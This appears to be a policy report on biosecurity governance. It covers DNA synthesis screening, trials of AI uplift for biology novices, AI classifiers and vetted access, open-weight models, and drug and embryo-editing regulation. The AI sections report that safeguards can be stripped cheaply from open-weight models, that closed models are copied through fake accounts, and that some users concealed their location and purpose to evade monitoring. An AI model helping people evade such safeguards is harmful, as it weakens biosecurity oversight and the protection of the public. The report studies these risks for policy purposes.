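Under the European proposal, suppliers would have to check that customers have a legitimate need and report suspicious transactions, and member states would audit suppliers according to risk. Benchtop synthesizers would need built-in screening. The proposal leaves some practical questions to later legislation. Peresson and Stadler want the Commission to clarify how the duties apply to non-EU suppliers that sell into the EU, and whether current screening methods are adequate for RNA.

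Britain's guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023, and following it is not a condition of funding. *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (Internet Info Agency, 2026) reports that the government is considering a law on customer checks and suspicious orders, but the outlet is minor and the plan may change. New Zealand included mandatory screening in a wider gene technology bill, which stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

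China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, but its share of sales looks much smaller. Zhang (2025), in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, puts the Chinese market at 0.9 billion yuan out of 7.16 billion worldwide in 2023, or about an eighth. The figures come from different counts, but together they suggest that China has many small suppliers, the kind that voluntary schemes reach least. Two of its largest firms, BGI and GenScript, belong to the international consortium.

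Three Tianjin University scholars, Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), argue in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening* that list-based regulation cannot keep up with new synthetic genes and that China should soon build its own screening system. According to ChinaTalk, parts of China's Biosecurity Law could already support such a system, and customer checks would probably be easier there because the state already verifies the identity of most of the population.

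Rules in one country can influence suppliers elsewhere. American buyers make about 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a rule for the whole American market could reduce risk from roughly half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell there. NSTM-6 has less influence because it applies only to federally funded buyers. In May 2026, more than 120 people asked Australia's agriculture minister to refuse imports of synthetic DNA from suppliers that do not screen, which they said she could do under existing law, according to EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026).

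Berman would go further and negotiate a binding international agreement, because it is easier to order DNA from another country than to inspect suppliers there. Zakaria and colleagues worry about setting the initial standard too high. In many countries screening is absent from policy debate, and suppliers there may give up if they must start with software that can judge AI-designed sequences. They recommend beginning with basic matching and identity checks, for which IBBIS offers free software. The funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). Only about one supplier in ten visibly screens today.

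Washington and Beijing may find it easier to agree on screening than on chips or missiles. ChinaTalk recommends adding screening to the two governments' talks on AI, because each country protects itself by screening even if the other does less. Detecting cheating would also conflict much less with keeping secrets, since neither country would have to open military sites to the other's inspectors. Warning each other about suspicious customers would be harder. Mehta and Hopkins think that mistrust between the two countries can already inhibit such exchanges.

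## Restricting access to AI models, biological design tools and data

Controls on AI models and biological data apply while people are still learning and designing. A DNA supplier learns about a project only when an order arrives, after the customer has chosen what to make. The value of these earlier controls depends on how much AI adds to people's abilities, which researchers began to measure in large laboratory trials in 2025.

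### Trials with beginners

In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology specialists on questions about fixing failed experiments in their own fields. Until then, according to METR (2026), AI companies could cite weak scores on biology tests as evidence that a model was not dangerous. They lost that evidence once models outscored experts. The tests also could not measure whether a beginner could turn good written advice into a working experiment.

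*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that question. The trial gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had the internet alone. The five tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, the models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

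Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing human cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

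So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only about a third of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI slightly reducing performance or doubling it, but they make a much larger gain unlikely.

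The result surprised most specialists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions made beforehand by 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the outcome.

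Results for written work were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio.

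| | Beginners with AI | Beginners with internet only | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory:** finished the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Not tested |
| **Laboratory:** grew human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Not tested |
| **Written:** Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% | 22.2% |
| **Written:** Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% | 31.0% |

Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, although the experts had at most 30 minutes for each question. On most tests the models scored even higher working alone. AI gave no advantage on a virology design task for which every participant received the key research paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect the paper already supplied what AI would otherwise have helped people find, but they also report flaws in how they ran the task.

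Hong and colleagues suggest that the models' strong scores on written tests did not carry over to lab work because experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. Over the eight weeks, AI users lost some confidence in the models, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

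Both studies used models from mid-2025, and four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. METR recommends a new trial about every six months and says the main obstacle is finding skilled staff rather than money, since this one cost only $1.9 million. It also wants researchers to start designing trials with experts, who are harder to recruit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that scientists in neighbouring fields may gain by using AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. It also describes two earlier exercises, by OpenAI and RAND, that found no significant uplift from the models of the time. The laboratory trial's finding of little uplift therefore applies to beginners using models that are now a year and a half old.

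### The objection that skill is the real barrier

Sceptics have long argued that would-be attackers are not held back by a lack of information. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working beside someone experienced and cannot get from a text. The failures of the Aum Shinrikyo cult fit this view. Sam Weiss Evans argued in *Biosecurity Governance for the Real World* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2016) that governments wrongly treat dangerous knowledge as a set of separate facts to release or withhold, when training, resources and intent determine whether a published article leads to a threat. If he is right, restricting what a chatbot will explain gives less protection than it seems to.

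The trial partly supports the objection. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show technique. But more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be especially hard without a mentor.

A reanalysis of the trial's records weakens the objection further. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined a task in which participants chose pieces of DNA from a supplied set and then joined them by hand. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly but only 12 had succeeded at the bench, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method. Measured against those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%, compared with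 21% under the original coding.

Many of the others failed at a step that needed no manual skill, and the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41% may overstate how well beginners in general would do, because people who chose correctly were probably already more capable. Still, if bad advice caused many of the failures, better models could remove that obstacle without anyone becoming more skilled.

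Their colleagues Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills. This is expert judgement, and the low completion rates in the trial count somewhat against it.

Automation could also reduce the need for skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. Turner cautions that people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed some of its breakdowns, and that the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, without living cells. Nobody has shown that a beginner could do dangerous work with such a system. The need for tacit knowledge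 probably still protects against the least capable people, but it cannot reliably replace other controls because nobody can say how long the protection will last.

### The first AI-designed viral genomes

Biological design tools may let experts do something new, whereas chatbots mostly help people do what experts already can. In April 2025 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that AI tools could not yet design a self-replicating organism such as a virus. Five months later, according to Palya and Nelson (2026) in *ADAPT*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute published the first working genomes written by AI.

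Of the 285 bacteriophage genomes that the team synthesised, 16 were successful. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* identifies the design tools as Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that learn patterns in genomes much as chatbots learn patterns in text. The researchers based the designs on ΦX174, a well-studied phage with one of the smallest genomes known, about 5,400 nucleotides long.

The phrase "AI-designed virus" overstates the achievement. The team started from a natural template, and Palya and Nelson note that the new genomes are so similar to natural ones that ordinary DNA screening would recognise them. A virus that infects people would probably be harder to design, because it has to deal with an immune system and usually has a longer genome. However, an official assessment of what AI could not do went out of date within five months.

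General-purpose models have since begun to operate specialist tools. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September 2026, describes giving the company's Mythos 5.1 model open-source software for designing proteins that attach to chosen targets. Nearly half of the designs worked when outside laboratories tested them, compared with a usual rate of 10–15%. A policy that covered only chatbots, or only design tools, would miss this combination.

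### Refusals and classifiers

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also run classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and intervene when they detect restricted content.

To build a classifier, Anthropic writes rules describing allowed and forbidden biology, generates training examples from them, trains the classifier on those examples and checks the result. When the classifier on Fable 5.1 detects a question about life-science research, it passes the question to a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer, though a less expert one.

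AI companies face the same false-alarm problem as DNA suppliers, because nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about viruses is a student, a patient or a scientist. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said its safeguards would frustrate some users and promised to reduce false alarms. Its later biology classifier interrupts harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often. Before that change, one company founder told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Professional biologists benefit least from the new classifier, since their research questions still go to the weaker model.

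It is harder to tell how much harm these safeguards prevent. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the people with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, and most participants used models released before biology classifiers became common. Anthropic says its revised classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no figure for those the classifier misses.

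Classifiers assess individual exchanges, but a worrying project may become visible only over weeks. A company that hosts a model can review that longer record. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, drawing on *The New York Times*, reports that in 2026 Anthropic closed several accounts whose users had concealed their location and the purpose of sensitive research. Anthropic could not establish whether they meant any harm, and at least one project could have had a legitimate scientific purpose. It closed the accounts because of the subject of the research combined with the concealment.

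Monitoring also reduces privacy. Companies with trade secrets often insist that an AI provider keep no record of their requests, which would leave nothing to review. Anthropic addresses this with a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer, which means the customer has to investigate its own staff.

### Vetting the users

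Managed access relaxes these restrictions for people who can show they need access. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Life scientists apply through a verification programme that Anthropic developed with the US government. By September, the programme had enrolled its first participants, all from American organisations. According to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*, Mythos 5 also stayed restricted to approved American organisations after the government lifted its June ban.

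OpenAI has gone further in opening its programme. Its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialist model that was initially available only to qualified business customers in the United States. Since September, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply. They must conduct research with a clear public benefit, have rules against misuse and limit the model to approved users in secure systems.

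OpenAI has a separate access tier for biology work with its ordinary models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets terms similar to those for a laboratory handling dangerous materials. An applicant must prove its identity and affiliation, describe its research and keep to the uses OpenAI approves. It must also have a channel for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats. It must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end its access at any time.

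A pharmaceutical company can meet such terms easily because it already has lawyers and security staff. A small university group or a start-up may struggle to meet them, and an independent researcher has no institution to apply through. The AI companies also decide which science counts as beneficial, and none of the published terms describes an appeal process. A public licensing body could offer one, although it would probably decide more slowly.

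Vetting checks credentials, which are a poor guide to intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. He would have passed almost any check of identity and affiliation. The conditions placed on people with access therefore matter more than the application form, and a programme still needs to monitor people after admitting them.

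Vetted access can also give defenders the best tools first. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers its biology models to governments and to developers of defences against disease. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive trusted access from OpenAI and Anthropic and up to £200 million of support, much of it in credits for using their models, according to a British government announcement reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

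### Controlling the data

Biological design tools can be much smaller than chatbots. Hindustan Times describes relatively light models that can design phages after extra training on good genomic data. A limit on computing power would not cover such models, so governments may have more success controlling the data used to train them.

To protect privacy, the US National Institutes of Health keeps much of its data on individuals' genomes in a controlled database, and researchers who want access must describe their project to a committee. A similar scheme for dangerous biology would leave most data public and restrict a small top tier, such as measurements of which genetic changes make a pathogen more harmful. Palya and Nelson propose such tiers for the data behind DNA screening. Vetted suppliers and regulators would see the sensitive data, a standing panel would oversee access, and the screening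 tools would remain widely available.

How much restricted access slows research depends on how much data is in the restricted tier and how fast the committee approves requests. In January 2020 Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus, and the American company Moderna finalized the sequence for its vaccine within days. A committee that took a month to approve each request would have delayed that work. Restricting data that is already public does little, because researchers and companies around the world hold copies. Tiers are most useful for new experiments, because funders can attach conditions before anyone collects the data.

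Developers can also leave dangerous data out of training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2's developers excluded data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. This approach requires no vetting or monitoring of users, and the protection applies wherever the model runs, but it makes the model less useful for designing vaccines and antiviral drugs.

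It is hard to decide what to remove from the text used to train chatbots. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) applied three keyword filters of increasing strictness to CORD-19, a large public collection of coronavirus research. The mildest removed 0.46% of the records, the middle one 20.87% and the strictest 70.40%. Filtering as heavily as the strictest would damage a model's medical knowledge, while the mildest may leave much of the sensitive material in place. Filters that judge meaning could do better than keyword filters, but someone would still have to decide which papers were dangerous.

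### Holding a model back

A developer that does not trust its safeguards can release a model in stages or keep it for itself. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages in 2019. It published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic took a more selective approach with Mythos. Axios reports that the company restricted access because of the model's advanced abilities in cybersecurity and biology.

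Staged release gives developers more time for testing. The eight-week laboratory trial took more than a year to prepare, and METR says that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it. Under METR's proposal for twice-yearly trials, some models would reach the public before anyone had tested them this way. That may be tolerable for a hosted model, because the developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. METR also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, since the recent biology classifiers probably took months to develop.

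When a company keeps a model in-house, the benefits go only to its staff and the few outsiders they invite, such as Citrini's team, which got its protein designs overnight. Independent researchers cannot test the model, so the public has to rely on the company's account of it. Withholding a model does not remove the danger, because employees can misuse it and thieves can steal its weights. It works best as a temporary measure, while a developer finishes a safeguard or warns the people at risk.

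### Why open weights cannot be recalled

Most of the safeguards on a hosted model depend on the developer's computers, so they do not protect copies that people run elsewhere. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot see the requests made to those copies, close a user's account or install a better classifier. Deleting the original file does not remove the copies that others have downloaded.

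| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Others can remove them by altering the model |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Lost, unless whoever runs the model chooses to install them |
| Vetting of users | Lost |
| Data left out of training | Persists until someone retrains the model on the missing data |

Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, tested several open-weight models with colleagues. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she says that the models were about as capable as frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. She adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack.

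Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such changes. Guerra says it is unclear whether they will ever succeed, and that hosted models are not tamper-proof either. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that leaving data out of training has worked better in language models than adding safeguards afterwards. But developers cannot stop others from later training the model on the missing data, much of which may be public. The paper identifies no earlier research on the risks of such retraining for biological models, so there is little evidence that the method works for design tools.

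Developers can also use closed models to build open ones. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, sometimes collecting those answers through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic warns that others could release models with the copied abilities but without safeguards, and it has added measures to make copying harder.

Publishers of open models often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already download, is low. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the open-weight developer Reflection, describes a trial based on this principle, in which twenty beginners used either Reflection's new model or Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection acknowledges that individual submissions can sway the averages of so small a group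 and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It says it is starting laboratory trials for more capable models.

Comparing a new model with those already available is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equal one is freely available. But if each model is only slightly more helpful than the last, every release passes the test while the total uplift keeps growing. A fixed baseline, such as what a beginner can do with the internet alone, would show the accumulated change. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses internet access as its baseline in a study of an unreleased model. The study had 527 teams of non-specialists working on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear problems, so such studies need not be as small as Reflection's.

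### Openness and restriction

Open models have benefits that hosted ones lack. Researchers can inspect them, repeat each other's results and adapt them to subjects that no company finds profitable. A hospital or drug company can run an open model on its own machines and keep confidential data there. Users also cannot lose access to an open model overnight, as Fable's customers did in June 2026. Restricted models draw on open work too, as when Mythos 5.1 designed its proteins with open-source tools. Openness also helps safety research. RAND's team needed the weights to show how easily the safeguards could be removed.

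A past case also offers some support. In 2011 an American advisory board objected to two papers on how bird flu might spread between mammals. According to Evans, the board dropped its concerns after the researchers added an account of their safety measures and the work's public-health purpose. He concludes that the solution was to communicate more. But the board's members already had the expertise to judge the papers, and a fuller explanation does not change what a malicious reader could learn.

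Those who favour restriction reply that a mistaken release of open weights cannot be undone, and that the people it harms may have had no say in it. By contrast, developers can make a hosted model safer within days if it proves too helpful. This difference justifies asking for stronger evidence before publishing the weights of the most capable models, including laboratory trials of models with advanced biological skills, but it does not justify treating every protein-folding program as a weapon. Google DeepMind takes an intermediate approach with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. It publishes the code but gives the weights only to academics who request them for non-commercial work. The company therefore has a record of who received the weights, although it relies on recipients not to pass them on.

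Restrictions by a few American companies cannot prevent others from publishing comparable models, and the best open models come from China. Restricting abilities that will eventually appear in open models mainly delays access to them. The value of the delay depends on whether defenders use it to develop vaccines and improve detection, and on whether DNA suppliers outside the federal rules start screening orders.

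## Licensing use on people: trials, approval, prescription and liability

AI companies have only recently begun to vet the users of their biology models. Medicine has licensed dangerous products for much longer, and most of its controls take effect when a product reaches a patient. Manufacturers keep producing a drug, but a regulator decides which uses they may sell it for, and a licensed professional decides who receives it. If the drug does harm, courts can make the manufacturer pay damages.

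### From the first volunteer to the pharmacy

The American system developed in response to disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a toxic solvent killed about 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe malformations in some 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe, while an FDA reviewer held up its approval in the United States. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug works for its stated purpose and to obtain consent from trial participants.

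A company that wants to test a drug sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The trial can begin if the agency raises no objection within 30 days and an independent ethics committee approves the plan. Doctors must explain the risks to volunteers, who can leave at any time. Phase 1 usually tests for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests up to several hundred patients for signs of benefit, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000. The FDA approves about one in ten drugs that enter trials.

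Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If n patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the highest rate of harm, p, that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A trial of 3,000 patients that finds no harm rules out only harms more common than about one in 1,000. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 2,000 has a 22% chance of never appearing in such a trial, but it would harm about 1,000 people once two million had taken the drug.

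Regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 80 million people had taken it by then. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle American claims.

Regulators approve a drug for a stated use. The FDA approved Casgevy, the first treatment based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease in patients aged 12 and over (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). Doctors may still prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, and by one estimate about a fifth of American prescriptions are for such uses. The FDA regulates what companies claim about their drugs but leaves medical judgement to doctors, who can lose their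 licences if they misuse that judgement.

Regulators can also move quickly for a single patient. In 2025 the FDA took about a week to authorise a gene-editing drug designed for one baby with a rare metabolic disease, and doctors in Philadelphia then treated him with it.

### Matching opioid production to medical need

Morphine and similar drugs need another layer of control because there is also an illegal market for them. Under a 1961 treaty, each government estimates every year how much of each drug its patients will need. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of 13 experts in Vienna, reviews the estimates and supplies its own for any government that sends none. In outline, the treaty then limits each country's supply:

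manufacture + imports ≤ medical use + use in making other drugs + exports + planned additions to stock

Every international shipment needs a permit from both governments, and both report what they traded so the Board can compare their figures. This resembles nuclear accounting, except that the limit comes from a forecast of legitimate demand. According to a press release published by UN Ukraine, the Board calls the system a success and says very little legally made medicine leaks into illegal markets. The Board is judging its own work, but the claim is plausible for wholesale trade, which it can observe.

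The system has been much less successful at supplying patients. IDPC's *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025), from a network of drug-policy organisations, reports that the world uses 33,547 kg of morphine a year directly for palliative care, but only 4,750 kg goes to low- and middle-income countries, where more than four-fifths of the world's people live. The Board estimates that minimally adequate use in every region would require at least 43,000 kg. There is enough raw material, and INCB (2026) suggests that the gap may come from some countries' own estimates of their needs. A government that has trained few doctors to prescribe morphine will record little use and may then request little.

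In the United States the estimates erred in the other direction. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets national production quotas partly from past sales and prescriptions. Purdue Pharma launched the opioid OxyContin in 1996 and told doctors that it was less prone to abuse than rival drugs. In 2007 an affiliated company pleaded guilty to misleading them. As doctors prescribed more, the apparent medical need grew, and the DEA raised the quota for oxycodone, the drug's active ingredient, several-fold between 2002 and 2013. UNODC's *Opioids for medical use* shows a similar trend worldwide, with supply rising strongly until 2013 and then declining.

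Much of the oxycodone that caused addiction was therefore legal at every step. A licensed company made it within its quota, and a licensed doctor prescribed it, often for an approved use. Low diversion from wholesale trade did not show that the drug was safe, because the harm came through prescriptions. When the authorities tightened prescribing, many users turned to heroin and illegally made fentanyl, which the quotas do not cover. Opioid overdoses killed more than 600,000 Americans between 1999 and 2021.

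Drug companies could inflate the quota system's measure of need through marketing. Suppliers of AI or gene synthesis could do the same under a similar system if regulators estimated legitimate demand from sales.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

Most gene therapy alters cells that patients do not pass on to their children. Heritable genome editing changes an egg, sperm cell or early embryo that becomes a child, so later generations can inherit the change. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which 70 had policies against it and none permitted it.

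In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. According to *Making sense of it all*, an ethics paper that quotes the official investigation, he had secretly organised a team in 2016 and used forged ethics documents to recruit eight couples. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team had other people take the volunteers' blood tests.

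In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues also received prison terms, one of them suspended, according to *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), from the state news agency Xinhua. The charge was practising medicine without a licence. Zou and colleagues note that China's 2003 guidelines already prohibited what he had done but set no specific penalty. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* compares his sentence with maximum terms of 10 years in Britain and 20 in France for similar conduct. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been a separate crime in China, according to *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*.

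Licensing governs providers who work openly and can be identified, but the He Jiankui case shows that it does little against concealment. China had ethics committees, rules for fertility clinics and a ban on pregnancies from gene-edited embryos, and He got past them with forged documents and substitute patients. The authorities began to investigate only after he publicised the births. Punishing him afterwards could not undo the edits, which the children will carry all their lives.

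### The World Health Organization's framework

The World Health Organization (WHO) appointed an expert committee within weeks of the announcement. The committee's governance framework, published in 2021, describes the tools available to governments and institutions, including laws, funding conditions, professional standards and patent licences. According to Health Policy Watch, the framework applies these tools to hypothetical cases, including a clinic offering heritable editing in a country with little oversight.

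A companion volume, the WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021), recommends a registry that admits only trials approved by an ethics committee, and a confidential way to report suspected abuses. It also asks the WHO to state that editing research should take place only in countries that can oversee it. The WHO's committee acknowledged that the organization cannot dictate global policy. Its best evidence that persuasion works comes from 2019, when the Director-General asked regulators not to approve pregnancies with edited embryos. Russia's health ministry then said it would not approve a project a Russian researcher had publicly proposed.

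That researcher had announced his plans, while He Jiankui had hidden his. The committee conceded that publishing all studies would not necessarily stop unprincipled scientists (Medical Xpress, *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research*, 2021). Peter Mills of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, welcomed the registry and the reporting channel but questioned whether any such mechanisms could be enough (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2023).

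### Companies and calls for a moratorium

For about a decade, the US Congress has added a paragraph of about 100 words on edited embryos to its annual spending bills. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that the paragraph prevents the FDA from considering any trial with these embryos, so nobody can lawfully begin a pregnancy with one. The ban lapses if Congress leaves the paragraph out of a single year's bill. Private laboratory research on embryos remains legal in most states.

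Patents also provide an unusual, private form of control. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which developed the more precise editing methods, told Undark that its written licences forbid use in human reproduction. Non-profit and government laboratories don't need a written licence for internal research, and the restriction lasts only while the patents are in force and the institute keeps its policy.

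Several start-ups are working towards clinical use of embryo editing. Cathy Tie founded Origin Genomics in March 2026, after her earlier company, Manhattan Genomics, closed. The new company aims to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes outweigh the risks, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). Tie calls editing a moral imperative, wants public money and new regulatory routes, and rules out enhancing traits such as intelligence, the Italian site TecnoAndroid reports in *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. Her company says it will work only in the United States.

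*The Wall Street Journal* reported that the start-up Preventive had considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. According to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*, Preventive denied that it was working towards a baby and said its research was purely pre-clinical. Undark quotes a biologist who told investors and scientists in 2025 that a well-funded team could implant edited embryos in another country within 12 to 24 months.

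Three professional bodies have asked for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). They repeated the call in November 2025 in response to the companies (ISCT 2025, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*). One of the three, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, represents firms that develop gene therapies for existing patients and could suffer from a scandal over embryos. Independent scientists share the safety argument, so that interest does not weaken it. The stem-cell biologist Knoepfler also wants a temporary moratorium because the science is advancing so quickly (2026, *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*).

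Two studies in June 2026 strengthened the companies' case. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes how teams at Cambridge and Columbia universities used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. It caused less chromosome damage than the older method. But some embryos were mosaics, with the edit in only some of their cells, and both teams found unintended changes elsewhere in the genome. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a mosaic embryo may pass the test and still carry errors.

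Ordinary drug trials cannot easily settle these doubts. The first trial would produce a child who had not consented, and researchers could not oblige that child to attend check-ups for life. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, told Hunt that nobody can test a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and a child.

Trials would also have few cases to learn from. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already have their embryos screened and choose an unaffected one. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 inherited disorders, which found that fewer than a dozen US births a year are to parents certain to pass on the disease to every embryo. Even at twelve a year, reaching 300 births would take 25 years, and 300 healthy children would rule out only harms more common than one in 100. Trials could recruit faster in sub-Saharan Africa, where thousands of couples may be certain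 to pass on sickle cell disease, but this would place most of the early risk on families in poorer countries.

Supporters reply that screening fails some couples. TecnoAndroid describes a Californian couple whose three cycles of fertility treatment produced eight embryos with normal chromosomes, only three of which lacked the father's disease gene. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, still see too little medical need to justify the risk within the next ten years.

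Britain took a middle course in 2015, when Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation. The treatment replaces faulty DNA outside the cell nucleus, and daughters can pass the change on to their children. The fertility regulator licenses the clinic and approves each patient separately. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births. The same model would let a regulator examine the evidence for embryo editing, a review that the American spending rule forbids, but it works only where fertility clinics already need a licence.

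### Approving medical AI

Software that diagnoses disease falls under the rules for medical devices. In 2018 the FDA authorised the first AI system that makes a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. The software examines photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. In a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild damage and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest. It is authorised only for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with this damage. A positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist.

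Most medical AI has an easier path to market. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, the great majority because their makers showed they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no new trial on patients. Because software changes more often than drugs do, Congress in 2022 let companies include a plan for future updates in their application and then make those changes without applying again.

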